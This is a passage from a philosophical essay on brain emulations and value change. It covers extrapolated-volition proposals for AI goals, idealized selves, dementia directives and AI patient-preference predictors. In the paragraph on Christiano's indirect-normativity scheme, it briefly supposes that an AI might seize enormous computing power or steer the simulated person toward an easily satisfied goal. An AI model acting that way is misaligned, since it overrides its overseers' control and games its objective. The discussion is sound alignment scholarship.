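If the scan had caught Anna halfway through such a change, it would have recorded a half-formed value along with her wish to understand it better. An emulation that kept running could continue the effort, while one that an operator reset every evening would make the same first attempt every day. Even if the effort continued, the finished value might be a bad one. Callard notes that values can also degenerate, but she assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements.

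### Whether caring depends on a living body

Some critics of uploading think that an emulation would soon lose the original person's outlook without her body. They argue that love and care make sense for a creature that needs comfort, falls ill and will die, but that a digital copy would have little need for them and would come to care about other things. They add that a steady supply of alcohol or cocaine would change what someone values even if their brain started out the same. In their view, a mind comes from the brain together with its body and surroundings. *Expanding Transformative Experience* lends this some support, because it traces our openness to transformative experiences to the vulnerability, dependence and affliction of human life.

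Drugs change what people value by changing how their brains work, and an accurate emulation would react the same way to a simulated drug, so the example of drugs doesn't show much. People who have been paralysed all their lives love their families, so caring doesn't require the ability to move. But they still have living bodies that get hungry and ill, and a copy without a body would be in a much stranger position.

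Defenders of emulation reply that the copy can have a body and surroundings too. Engineers could simulate hunger, hormones, tiredness and ageing, and the copy could live in a virtual world or act in ours through a robot. No one has shown this is impossible, though even Eon Systems' virtual fly mostly lacks internal states such as hunger.

This seems a good reply to the claim that emulations could never care as we do. But it means accepting that a brain scan is not enough. Someone also has to build the copy's body and surroundings, and their choices will affect how its values develop. An employer, for example, has little reason to give its emulated workers bodies that fall ill.

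Giving the copy something real to lose is harder than giving it a body. Suppose an operator put Anna's copy in a virtual house with a scripted father. If the copy knew he was scripted, it would be like a student nurse practising on a dummy. Hiding this from the copy would mean deceiving it about its own father's death. If the father were himself a conscious emulation, he would really suffer, and the operator would have made him ill for the sake of the copy's moral education.

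It would be better to let the copy help care for Anna's actual father. If it ran at human speed, it could talk to him by video at three in the morning and join the family's arguments about his treatment. It remembers him as its own father, so it would have something to lose. It wouldn't have Anna's aching back, and nobody knows how much that contributed to her change of mind. A record-based copy could talk to him and the family too, but its response would come from a language model rather than a reproduction of Anna's brain.

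### The case for the snapshot

The experiences a snapshot leaves out can also worsen someone's judgement. By the time her father dies, Anna has gone years without proper sleep, and on some nights she has wished it were over. McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks a desire can cloud a person's view of what a situation requires. Anna might mistake the effects of exhaustion for insight into dying. One younger participant in *Attitudes Towards Assisted Dying in Dementia* admitted to being perhaps "quite biased" after watching several loved ones die slowly. Courts keep a victim's relatives off the jury for a similar reason, even though the relatives know better than any juror what the crime has done.

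Other people can mislead her too. Kumar and May, who are optimistic about moral reasoning, warn that people invent reasons for what they already believe and spread arguments that benefit their own group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, even professional philosophers' judgements about hypothetical cases can depend on the order in which they read the cases. Someone who talked to Anna's running copy for years, and chose which cases it heard first, might be able to lead it far from her views, which nobody could do to a saved state while it is switched off.

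But a snapshot excludes only influences that come after it. Anna's scan preserves her mood that day, her wish for her friends' approval, and perhaps a fear of death that clouded her judgement as much as exhaustion did later. A snapshot also excludes all later influences, including good arguments as well as manipulation.

Whether that is worth it depends on how often lasting changes are improvements and how much harm the others do. Let g be the probability that a change is an improvement, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Accepting changes is better on average than blocking them when

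gB > (1 − g)H

If 70% of changes are improvements, and a good change does as much good as a bad one does harm, accepting them all is better than blocking them all, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. If a bad change does four times as much harm as a good one does good, blocking them all is better, because 4 × 0.3 is 1.2, which is more than 0.7. So there is more reason to freeze a copy that controls a hospital than one that discusses hard choices with Anna's friends. Nobody has measured what share of changes are improvements, and people who disagree about assisted dying would disagree about whether Anna's own change was one.

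Anna could also use the snapshot to check her later judgement. At 50 she could run a copy from it, tell the copy about the two patients on the corridor and the greedy nephew, and see which verdict it gave up. If the copy came to agree with her, she would know that a rested person with her old values could reach her view by argument alone. If it didn't, exhaustion might have distorted her judgement, or she might have understood something at her father's bedside that she couldn't put into words.

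## Could an emulation carry a person's moral development further?

Anna at 50 could use her old scan to check a change of mind she has already had. A copy could also go ahead of her and spend centuries on moral questions she will never have time for. Anyone who relied on its conclusions would be trusting the way Anna forms opinions, rather than the opinions she held on the day of the scan. Several writers on AI have proposed something like this for specifying what a very powerful AI should aim at, because they didn't trust anyone's present values enough to make them permanent.

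### The trouble with fixing present values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and that people still remember when black Americans rode at the back of the bus. We may accept something today that our descendants will consider a crime, and an AI that enforced our present values forever would enforce that crime as well. His half-serious suggestions for what it might be include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

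If the Greek city of Syracuse had stored the mind of a respected citizen in the third century BC, and its rulers had consulted him, unchanged, about every law since, they would still be taking advice from a man who approved of slavery.

Yudkowsky's essay *Archimedes’s Chronophone* (2007) explains why giving someone in the past better opinions would not show us how to improve our own. It describes a telephone to Archimedes, in ancient Syracuse, that transmits the thinking behind a message instead of the words. If you tell him that women should have the vote, you are repeating what your own culture considers wise, so he hears what his culture considers wise, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. If you construct a careful argument for equality before the law, he hears a careful argument for the privileges of rich landowners. In both cases you started with the conclusion and then looked for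 support.

Like Archimedes, we can't look up the future's right answers and work back to them. The first people to turn against slavery didn't set out to persuade themselves that it was wrong. According to the essay, doubt has to be real to reach Archimedes. Someone who has seriously wondered whether our accepted methods of inquiry are mistaken could pass on an equally deep doubt about the methods of ancient Greece.

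Copying someone's way of thinking is therefore not enough. If the citizen's habit was to defend whatever respectable people believed, a thousand more years of thinking would give him better arguments for slavery. His copy would need the habits that led other people to change their minds, and someone would have to recognise those habits without knowing what conclusions they would lead to.

It is also unclear what counts as the same way of thinking. One reader of the essay suggested praising space exploration, in the hope that Archimedes would hear a case for sending ships to new lands. Another wondered whether the telephone would translate more abstractly. Exploration has brought our culture centuries of success, so Archimedes might hear praise for whatever had done the same for the Greeks, such as philosophy. Anna's change of mind about assisted dying can also be described in different ways.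 She might tend to remove inconsistencies, to trust what she learns from looking after people, or to come round to her brother's opinions eventually. All three descriptions fit that change, but they could lead to different views about animals. An emulation would reproduce whatever went on in her brain, so nobody would have to choose a description, but somebody would still have to choose what the emulation read and whom it met.

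### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky illustrates his proposal with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. To extrapolate that volition, an AI would use a full readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, to work out what he would want under better conditions. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that people would know themselves perfectly and have considered all the arguments.

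These conditions do more than correct mistakes of fact. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred really hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The standard comes from Fred's own wish to be less hateful.

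When asked how anyone could calculate such a thing, Yudkowsky described the ideal result as what would happen if you gave a mind new knowledge, let it think for a year, or watched its opinions as it grew up for fifty years. Running an emulation would nearly do this. He would prefer the AI to predict the outcome without creating a conscious person, but he worried that this restriction might bias the prediction.

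He uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Anna's view at 50 is probably at a medium distance from Anna at 40.

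Yudkowsky suggested that our distant future selves should find it easier to forbid us things than to command them. If there is an 80% chance that those selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, we don't have a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but we probably do have a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

He also considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted future and answer yes or no before the AI acted. But a good future might horrify the judge. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been glad to learn that slavery had ended, but they would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might then have wondered whether abolition was a good idea.

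One of his arguments for extrapolation works like the chronophone. He imagines programmers whose values you find appalling, but who are careful and sincerely afraid of making a mistake. They won't adopt your values just because you tell them to, but they might agree to have the AI work out what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. He argues that if this is the best advice you could give them, you should probably follow it too.

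An emulation's advice helps a person only if reflection would improve that person morally. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, and someone who relied on that claim might give up slavery after learning that it was false. A slaveholder who knew all the facts but didn't care about slaves would need to change in some other way. Yudkowsky acknowledges a real possibility that most of humanity would still be selfish after the extrapolation he proposes.

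### One simulated person with centuries to think

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for telling an AI how to find the right values instead of listing them. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains the heart of Christiano's proposal, which works roughly as follows:

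1. Researchers choose a person and define a mathematical model of that person's brain.
2. They specify an environment in which the modelled person would spend centuries thinking about what is good, with a powerful computer to help.
3. The person finally states what to value, in a form that gives every possible future a score.
4. The AI acts to make the score of the actual future as high as it can.

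A short note called *Indirect decision theory* writes the same idea as a formula. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

and the AI should choose the action with the highest expected U.

The AI only has to estimate how the centuries of reflection would end, without running them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to estimating the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but their number is exactly defined, and a standard theorem shows that about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime.

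Suppose the AI uses Anna at 40 and thinks it 60% likely that she would end up in favour of legal assisted dying. The AI can permanently legalise assisted dying, permanently ban it, or try an easily repealed law in one region. Anna would give 10 to whichever permanent law she ended up favouring, 0 to the other, and 7 to the trial in either case. Legalising then has an expected score of 6, banning 4 and the trial 7, so the AI should start with the trial. An AI that isn't sure what its simulated person would say has a reason to prefer choices it can reverse.

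Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way of controlling AI, but knew of no earlier precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without further restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. One worry is that an AI might become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. It might also seize enormous computing power to improve its estimate. The simulated person would have to be out of the AI's reach, because the AI would score best if the person chose a goal that was easy to satisfy.

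The scheme leaves a hard problem to an imaginary person, which makes most sense if real people are about to run out of time to solve it themselves. It also needs that person to be sensible enough to see how much they don't know. Otherwise they might choose a foolish goal right away, without using the thousand years and powerful computer available to them.

### What isolation might do to the thinker

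A person who spends centuries alone with a computer may not become wiser. Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People usually grow up among others, and he thought the people around them are part of what makes them kind. Megan Phelps-Roper's departure from her church supports this view, because she took the arguments seriously only once friends were making them.

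The obvious remedy is to give Anna's simulation others to talk to. Copies of Anna would share her blind spots. If the researchers included other people, the result would also depend on whom they invited and how the group settled its disagreements. Yudkowsky's version includes everyone, which is one reason *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers it.

The model's body also affects its moral reasoning. The post's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But our own ability to suffer seems to be part of why we sympathise with people who are suffering. Perhaps the model should feel hunger but make no decisions until it has eaten. The author also thinks best on a walk, or lying face down on a couch. Each choice about what to simulate is partly a judgment about what matters in moral reasoning, not just an engineering decision.

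Nobody knows how long the reflection should last, either. The post suggests that the model's moral philosophy might eventually stabilise, which would give the researchers a natural stopping point. But Hanson expects old minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. If Anna's opinions hadn't changed for a hundred years, she might have found her answer or lost the ability to look for another. A younger copy could help tell which had happened by checking her conclusions, if it could follow the reasoning.

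### The order of arguments

Two copies of Anna could consider all the same arguments and still disagree. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) raises this possibility with an everyday example. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical job in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. Had you met someone else first, you might have read the same books ten years later and thought little of them.

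The order in which Anna's simulation reads books could affect the moral views she ends up with. One book argues that your life is yours to end, and another that nobody can truly consent to their own death. If she reads the first and finds it convincing, she reads the second as an opponent of its argument. The reverse would happen if she began with the second. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders. Most of these might lead her to the same views, but nobody could assume that in advance.

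Sometimes it is unclear whether Anna should read a book at all. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. Someone who cares about other people, and learns that the novel would do this to them, would call it brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. If the ideal thinker should take in everything, Anna has to read the novel. She could instead avoid anything that would change her in ways she now dislikes, but that rule would also have kept the citizen of Syracuse away from the case against slavery.

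### Small errors over a long time

A model of Anna's brain would contain faults, and their effects could grow over centuries. If one fault made the emulation give loyalty more weight than the real Anna would, and the gap compounded at 1% a year, after 300 years she would give it about 20 times as much weight, since 1.01³⁰⁰ is 19.8. She might notice that loyalty was crowding out everything else and correct herself while the error was still small, but she would be checking her judgement with the same faulty brain.

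Even a small error in the final answer might matter a great deal if a powerful AI acted on it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. The harm depends on how a person's values combine. Suppose Anna cares about ten things but her simulation forgets to mention one of them, and the AI has 100 units of resources to share out. If each thing is worth the square root of the resources it gets, and these values add up, ten equal shares are worth a total of 31.6. Dividing everything equally among the nine she mentioned is worth 30.0, a loss of only 5%. If the values multiply instead, because a life missing any one of the ten would be worthless to her, the total falls to zero.

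The post considers the reply that the right values might stand out so clearly that almost anyone who thought long enough would find them, whatever mistakes they made on the way. Its author thinks this is possible but wouldn't stake the future on it, and suggests looking for ways to make AI safe that don't involve maximising anything.

### People who don't want to reflect

Some people would refuse to let a copy think on their behalf. A believer might say, "If I would lose my faith by learning more, then I don't want to learn more." Others may hold on to a moral view because their friends would reject them for questioning it. The young Russian in Parfit's story signed away his estates because he expected to change his mind and thought the change would be a mistake.

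Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about which of their desires it should include, except when they are muddled about what they want. If Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond is in box B, but would be indignant at finding box A empty, his refusal doesn't settle what he wants. This exception covers a believer who would be angry to learn that they had built their life on a forgery, but not one who has thought about that possibility and would still prefer to go on believing. If the AI extrapolates the second believer's views anyway, it imposes a love of truth that they don't share, but if it respects their refusal, it does what the rulers of Syracuse did with their citizen.

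Refusing long reflection is sometimes reasonable. People who are unsure of their values have much to gain from it and little to lose, but someone firmly convinced that, for example, torture is always wrong might lose a conviction they consider worth fighting for. They could ask for a limited reflection that fills in the details of their outlook and leaves that conviction unchanged.

### Many ideal selves

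Carlsmith doubts that there is one correct idealised Anna. If there were, the difficulties above would be less troubling, even if nobody could find her exactly. The essay criticises the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. People are a tangle of feelings, principles and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into definite values, and different processes of idealisation would produce different values. The task would be straightforward if people stored their ultimate goals separately from their knowledge, as a simple robot might, because engineers could then improve the knowledge and leave the goals alone.

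Anna can't work out from information alone how much a dying patient's control should count against the safety of other frightened patients, so it isn't enough to define her ideal self as the one with all the information. A being that knew everything might also be nothing like her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose perfect world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns it can't explain, and who insists that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has seen something precious or gone wrong.

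If she instead chooses the process she favours now, her present preference among processes becomes the one opinion that nothing can correct, and she may be torn between several processes anyway. Leaving the choice to her ideal self is circular, because she needs a process to find out who that is. An ideal self's approval of the process that made it is also weak evidence that the process was good, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem, and thought the extrapolation had to begin with a person's present idea of wisdom and improve it step by step.

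Adding more checks doesn't end the difficulty. If ten copies of Anna think for a thousand years and examine one another's reasoning, someone can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies or a million years.

### How much agreement is enough

One reply is that the processes may converge. The books, the weather and the choice of companions may make little difference once someone has thought for long enough. If so, it hardly matters which reasonable process Anna picks. No one has ever reflected for centuries, so there is no direct evidence about this.

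The idealised selves may also agree on enough to be useful, even if they don't agree on everything. Suppose researchers could consult 100 versions of Anna, each of which had reflected in a different way. Sixty favour assisted dying on request, forty would allow it only in the last weeks of life, and all hundred condemn leaving patients in pain that doctors could relieve. Anna could then be confident that leaving those patients in pain is wrong, and treat the question of how widely to allow assisted dying as open. Carlsmith thinks such partial agreement is plausible. For example, none of his own remotely plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to leave options open wherever the extrapolation gives widely differing results.

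Others argue that we should bet on convergence whatever its chances, because we gain by following one of the processes if they converge and lose nothing if they don't, since no answer is then better than another. But if they don't converge, someone with a firm conviction may still lose something by giving it up for a result that a different reading list would have reversed.

Anna could also use her current judgment to choose among the ideal selves. Carlsmith goes further and recommends treating them as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that would lead to it. At some point a person has to decide what to care about, and in Carlsmith's view that decision partly creates their values. On this view, a simulation could not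 discover what Anna really values and spare her the decision.

Most of this argument assumes that there are no moral facts independent of what people would value. If there are such facts, the ideal selves' judgments are more like evidence about them. When the ideal selves contradict one another about the same moral fact, at least some of them must be mistaken, but there is still a right answer. The value of long reflection would then depend on how reliably it finds the truth, which nobody knows how to check.

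### Living people who think for a long time

Many of these objections apply equally to Anna herself. She will meet arguments in one of millions of possible orders, mostly by accident. She will make mistakes she never notices, and she may close her mind on painful subjects. She could also become many different people, and nothing marks one of them as the real Anna. Every philosopher's conclusions also depend on the order in which they met the arguments, so this dependence seems to make all such conclusions, including a copy's, less certain rather than worthless.

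Other objections apply mainly to the simulation, which may model the brain inaccurately, keeps the person in a cell and requires someone to decide whether they should feel hunger. Anna faces none of these problems. She will also live for decades rather than centuries, so an odd tendency has less time to grow, and other people will tell her when she is becoming strange. She can act on a conclusion, see what happens and change her mind, as supporters of a new law sometimes do after a few years. The simulated person in Christiano's scheme gives an answer at the end and never sees what the AI does with it. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, because the AI would keep looking for later regrets and could replace its own rules.

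One advantage the simulation would have over Anna is that researchers, if they could run it, could vary the order of the books between copies, as the hospital could with Walter's briefings. Anna lives only once, so she will never find out whether she would have changed her mind about assisted dying if she had first heard her brother's arguments after her father's death.

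## When a person and a copy disagree, whose values count?

Anna and her copy can disagree about assisted dying for years without anyone having to choose between them. Someone has to choose when action is needed, for instance when a doctor needs a decision about Anna's treatment. The wife in Parfit's story of the young Russian faces this kind of choice when she has to decide whether to obey her husband or the younger man he used to be. A saved copy of the younger man could make that decision in her place.

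### A saved copy in the wife's place

The young man signed a document giving his future estates to the peasants, and his wife promised not to let him revoke it. He told her that his later wishes shouldn't count because he regarded his ideals as essential to him. If he lost them, she should think that he had ceased to exist and that her husband was only his later self. Parfit notes that a person of sound mind who receives a promise can normally release the promiser from it, whatever it was about. But if the young man who received the wife's promise was a different person from her husband now, her husband can't release her, just as nobody can release you from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

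Now suppose the document requires the consent of the young man's emulation instead of his wife's. A notary keeps the saved state and starts it whenever the husband asks to revoke the gift. The copy doesn't need a promise to make it refuse, because it still has the young man's ideals. Unlike the wife, it could also agree on his behalf. If a reform had already given the peasants land and they now wanted a school, the copy might decide that selling the estates would serve its ideals better. The copy can therefore tell us better than the wife can what the young man would have wanted.

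Being a good witness doesn't give the copy a right to the land. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's reasoning undermines the young man's own position. If the husband is a different self and so can't release his wife from her promise, then the young man had no power to bind him either. The young man had not yet inherited anything when he signed, so he was giving away somebody else's land. Parfit himself finds it plausible that someone who makes a promise for "all my later selves" binds only their present self.

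If the young man and the husband are instead one person, the young man was entitled to sign, but by the usual rule the husband is entitled to change his mind. The copy's veto is hard to justify either way. The case would be different if the young man had promised the land to the peasants, because they could hold him to it whatever he or the copy later thought.

Beck also points out that the wife has changed. If twenty years can give the husband a new self, they can give her one too, and her new self may not be bound by the old promise. The husband still has many of the young man's memories and character traits, so he may keep some of the young man's right to release her from it. A saved copy, unlike the wife, hasn't aged, so it avoids the first problem. But it can't claim to be all that is left of the young man while the husband is alive and remembers being him.

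Anna's copy has a weaker claim than the Russian's, because Anna at 40 never asked anyone to hold her to her opinion of assisted dying.

### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about whether an earlier self may decide for a later one. In an advance directive, a person leaves instructions for their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient who identifies with her intellect and doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has it, she stops caring about her intellect and enjoys gardening and listening to music. If she then catches pneumonia, her doctors must choose between her directive and her apparent interest in staying alive.

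In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) distinguishes between seeing a person with dementia as she is now and seeing her in light of her whole life. In later work he argued for following her advance directive. He held that a competent person's right to autonomy covers decisions about how they will be treated if they develop dementia, which he called precedent autonomy.

Dworkin's argument depends on two kinds of interest. An experiential interest is an interest in having good experiences, and it lapses when the person can no longer have them. A critical interest is an interest in having what one cares about come true, and it can persist after one stops caring. We can preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake, although he will never know. Similarly, Dworkin thinks the patient still has an interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, even if she has forgotten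 that view. But her earlier self has authority only because she can no longer act from conviction or a sense of self.

Rebecca Dresser objects that a medical decision can affect only the patient's present and future. Nobody can go back and fulfil a past wish, though it may be sad that it went unfulfilled. The patient may even have changed so much that they are no longer the person who wrote the advance directive. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

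Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's account of what such patients have lost. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a visit to her daughter but still value her family. Dworkin would say she has lost her autonomy because she can't run her life by her own values. Jaworska thinks it is enough that the woman still has values, and that other people should help her act on them.

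The parallel with copies fails because Anna at 50 is fully competent. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about patients who can no longer manage their own lives, and none of them gives a reason to overrule somebody who can. Anna has also replaced her old view with a new one. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* reports that some writers on dementia argue that the disease takes away a person's values rather than changing them.

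Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, turns this difference into a test. A value someone used to hold still bears on their interests if they can no longer understand what they valued and why. If they can still reflect on it critically and have dropped it, they have revised it, and the old value no longer counts. In one of his examples, Ms. Bell, who has dementia, happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. If she can no longer understand why it mattered to her, the old value still counts for something, even though she plainly still cares about making people happy. Anna can explain exactly why she once opposed assisted dying and where she thinks she went wrong, so by this test her snapshot has no claim on her.

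The test might give a snapshot some authority over a very old copy. An emulation that had lived for a thousand years among people who kept backups might no longer understand why anyone feared death. It would then have lost a value, as Ms. Bell may have done, and its saved state could represent what it had lost. But the test can't detect every improper change. If an engineer altered Anna's emulation so that it favoured assisted dying, it could still explain her old reasons.

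### An AI that predicts a patient's wishes

Suppose Anna develops dementia at 70 and has left no directive. The parallel now holds, but the scan made when she was 40 is still the wrong one to consult, because she changed her mind after it was made, while she was still competent. Her doctors need to know what she thought when she could last decide for herself.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a record-based copy for such cases. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, health records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, then ask it what the patient would choose. The paper's example is a woman of 26 whose brain was badly damaged when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether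 she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor would give them an estimate of her choice, ideally with a measure of how sure she would have been, and the family would usually still decide.

Such a tool wouldn't need to be very accurate to be useful. A review cited by Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, found that relatives misjudge about a third of patients' choices in hypothetical cases. A prototype that used a different kind of machine learning predicted correctly up to 70.6% of the time. Two of its developers had earlier doubted that such a tool could work, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

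One objection is that the predictor would report the wishes of a past self. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) distinguishes a patient's present preferences about a future illness from the preferences of the person who will have that illness. It cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If all those changes affected the decision, a tool with a perfect record of every patient's earlier view would still be right only about 70% of the time. The paper replies that relatives can't foresee such changes either. Bishop similarly objects that a model built on static data can't allow for spiritual insight or the influence of a family's love. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of past conversations, whereas a model could include what the patient wrote last month. These replies show that the predictor may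 do no worse than a relative, but they don't show that either can detect a change of mind that left no evidence.

A more basic reply is that the predictor is meant to represent a past self, out of respect for the autonomy the patient used to have. In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) doubts that a prediction can respect autonomy, since autonomy belongs to people making their own decisions, and suggests that it could honour the patient's identity instead. If inferred values were enough, he argues, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo because she would probably approve. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that a competent patient's current choice has clear priority, and that inferred values matter only when she can't choose. So even the predictor's defenders would give a copy of Anna no authority over Anna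 at 50.

A patient's many past selves also pose a practical problem. The 2024 proposal lets people exclude old material, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect them. But someone who loses capacity suddenly may never have sorted through their records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that fine-tuning removes the date and context of what people said, so an old joke can count as much as a recent, serious remark. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show the family the patient's own words, dated and sourced. Anna's family could then see that she had changed her mind, and when. If she had never discussed the subject, the search would find nothing, whereas a fine-tuned model would still produce an answer. But the family would have to work out for themselves what her remarks imply for a situation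 she never imagined.

Funer and Hempeler think that even an accurate prediction has less authority than a directive, because a directive is the patient's decision and a prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided. A brain scan, however detailed, is also only evidence. Anna's scan at 40 contains her opinions, but having a scan made is not deciding that it should govern her later life. She could give a copy real authority by naming it in a directive as the one to consult if she lost capacity, and she could cancel that while she was competent. Other critics suggest a simpler way to turn a prediction into a decision: the model drafts a directive, and the person corrects and approves it in advance.

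The model could be built to predict either what patients would actually choose or what fits their deeper values. Earp and colleagues prefer deeper values, because a patient's fear of needles shouldn't keep them from a drug they need. This seems right for needles but riskier for moral opinions, because a relative who disliked Anna's later view could say that exhaustion had produced it and that her deeper values were those she had at 40.

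### Whether people approve of their own changes

If people generally approve of how their values have changed, that might be a reason to side with the later self. Wyeth thinks they usually do, so he worried less than one of his readers did that a fast copy would diverge from its original.

The reader was sceptical, since the person who endorses the change already has the new values. He guessed that about 70% of the apparent approval was a tautology, because people value what they now value. Another 20%, he guessed, came from a habit of justifying past decisions and making them look more consistent than they were. Only the remaining 10% was real agreement, meaning that the earlier self would have welcomed the change if asked. He could easily imagine that a version of himself hundreds of years on would horrify him.

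His percentages are guesses, but the argument is good. Suppose 95% of people whose values have improved approve of the change, and so do 90% of people whose values have got worse. If you thought Anna's values were equally likely to have improved or got worse, learning that she approves of the change should raise your estimate of the chance that they improved from 50% to only about 51%.

The argument doesn't favour the snapshot, though, because Anna at 40 would be judging her later opinion by her old values. A person's verdict is more informative when it goes against their current values. Some people admit that they have become harder or more selfish than they would like. If the Russian said this about himself in middle age, it would be much better evidence that he had changed for the worse than his fear of it as a young man.

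With saved states, researchers could measure the reader's 10%. They could start a copy of each of 100 people, describe how and why the original's values had since changed, and ask whether the change was an improvement. They would also need to describe an invented change in the opposite direction to a fresh copy of each person. If 60 copies approved of the real change and 55 approved of the invented one, most of the approval would show only that copies are easy to persuade.

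The reader also pointed out that a child of four or five would want his adult self to spend more money on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did. He thinks that minds become much more stable after childhood, and he isn't sure that children are complete agents. Those are reasonable grounds for not letting a five-year-old's values govern an adult. But if we discount the child's values because he is immature, Anna at 50 might discount her values at 40 for the same reason, and a copy that had lived 200 years might discount both.

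### Four rules

A family, a court or a company that had to settle such disagreements could adopt one of four simple rules. The table applies them to four disputes.

| Dispute | The original decides | The snapshot decides | The more experienced mind decides | Each decides only for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 50 and competent, chooses her own treatment | Anna | Her copy from 40 | Anna, unless a copy has lived longer | Anna |
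| A copy that has lived ten years since the scan refuses a reset | Anna | The saved state | Unclear, as both have lived 50 years | The running copy |
| Anna has dementia at 70 and left no directive | Anna as she is now | Her copy from 40 | Perhaps the copy that has lived longest | No answer |
| Anna and a running copy both claim her house | Anna | The saved state | Whichever has lived longer | No answer |

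Letting the original decide is right for a record-based copy that nobody takes to be conscious. Such a copy is supposed to report what Anna thinks, so if she disagrees with it, the copy is wrong. The rule is much harder to defend for an emulation that has spent ten years making friends and forming opinions, because Anna could have it reset for disagreeing with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock held that if a patient has become a different person, letting the earlier person control her affairs would violate her rights. If Anna's copy is a person, it could object to Anna's control on the same grounds.

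Following the snapshot's values would protect Anna from anyone who tried to manipulate her after the scan. But the date of the scan is arbitrary. If she had scans made at 8, 40 and 50, we would need a reason to prefer one of them. Using the earliest would mean following the values she had as a child. If she were scanned often, using the latest would give nearly the same answers as asking Anna. And if her family chose the scan from 40 because they agreed with it, the family would be making the decision.

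The rule that the more experienced mind decides has some support in the dementia debate. Jeff McMahan argues that the earlier person's interests should prevail over those of a patient who is no longer a person, partly because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and lived the longer part of the life. But he isn't comparing two competent people. Years of life are a poor measure of wisdom when comparing Anna with an emulation, and anyone with fast hardware could add to an emulation's total. Within days, a fast enough copy could have more years of experience than Anna, yet have spent all that time in a virtual office without ever seeing anyone ill.

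Even if the copy were wiser than Anna, it wouldn't follow that it could decide for her. She would be entitled to ignore its advice, even if doing so were foolish. Patients may likewise refuse treatment, though their doctors know more medicine. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* gives the examples of adults who make poor investments and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion.

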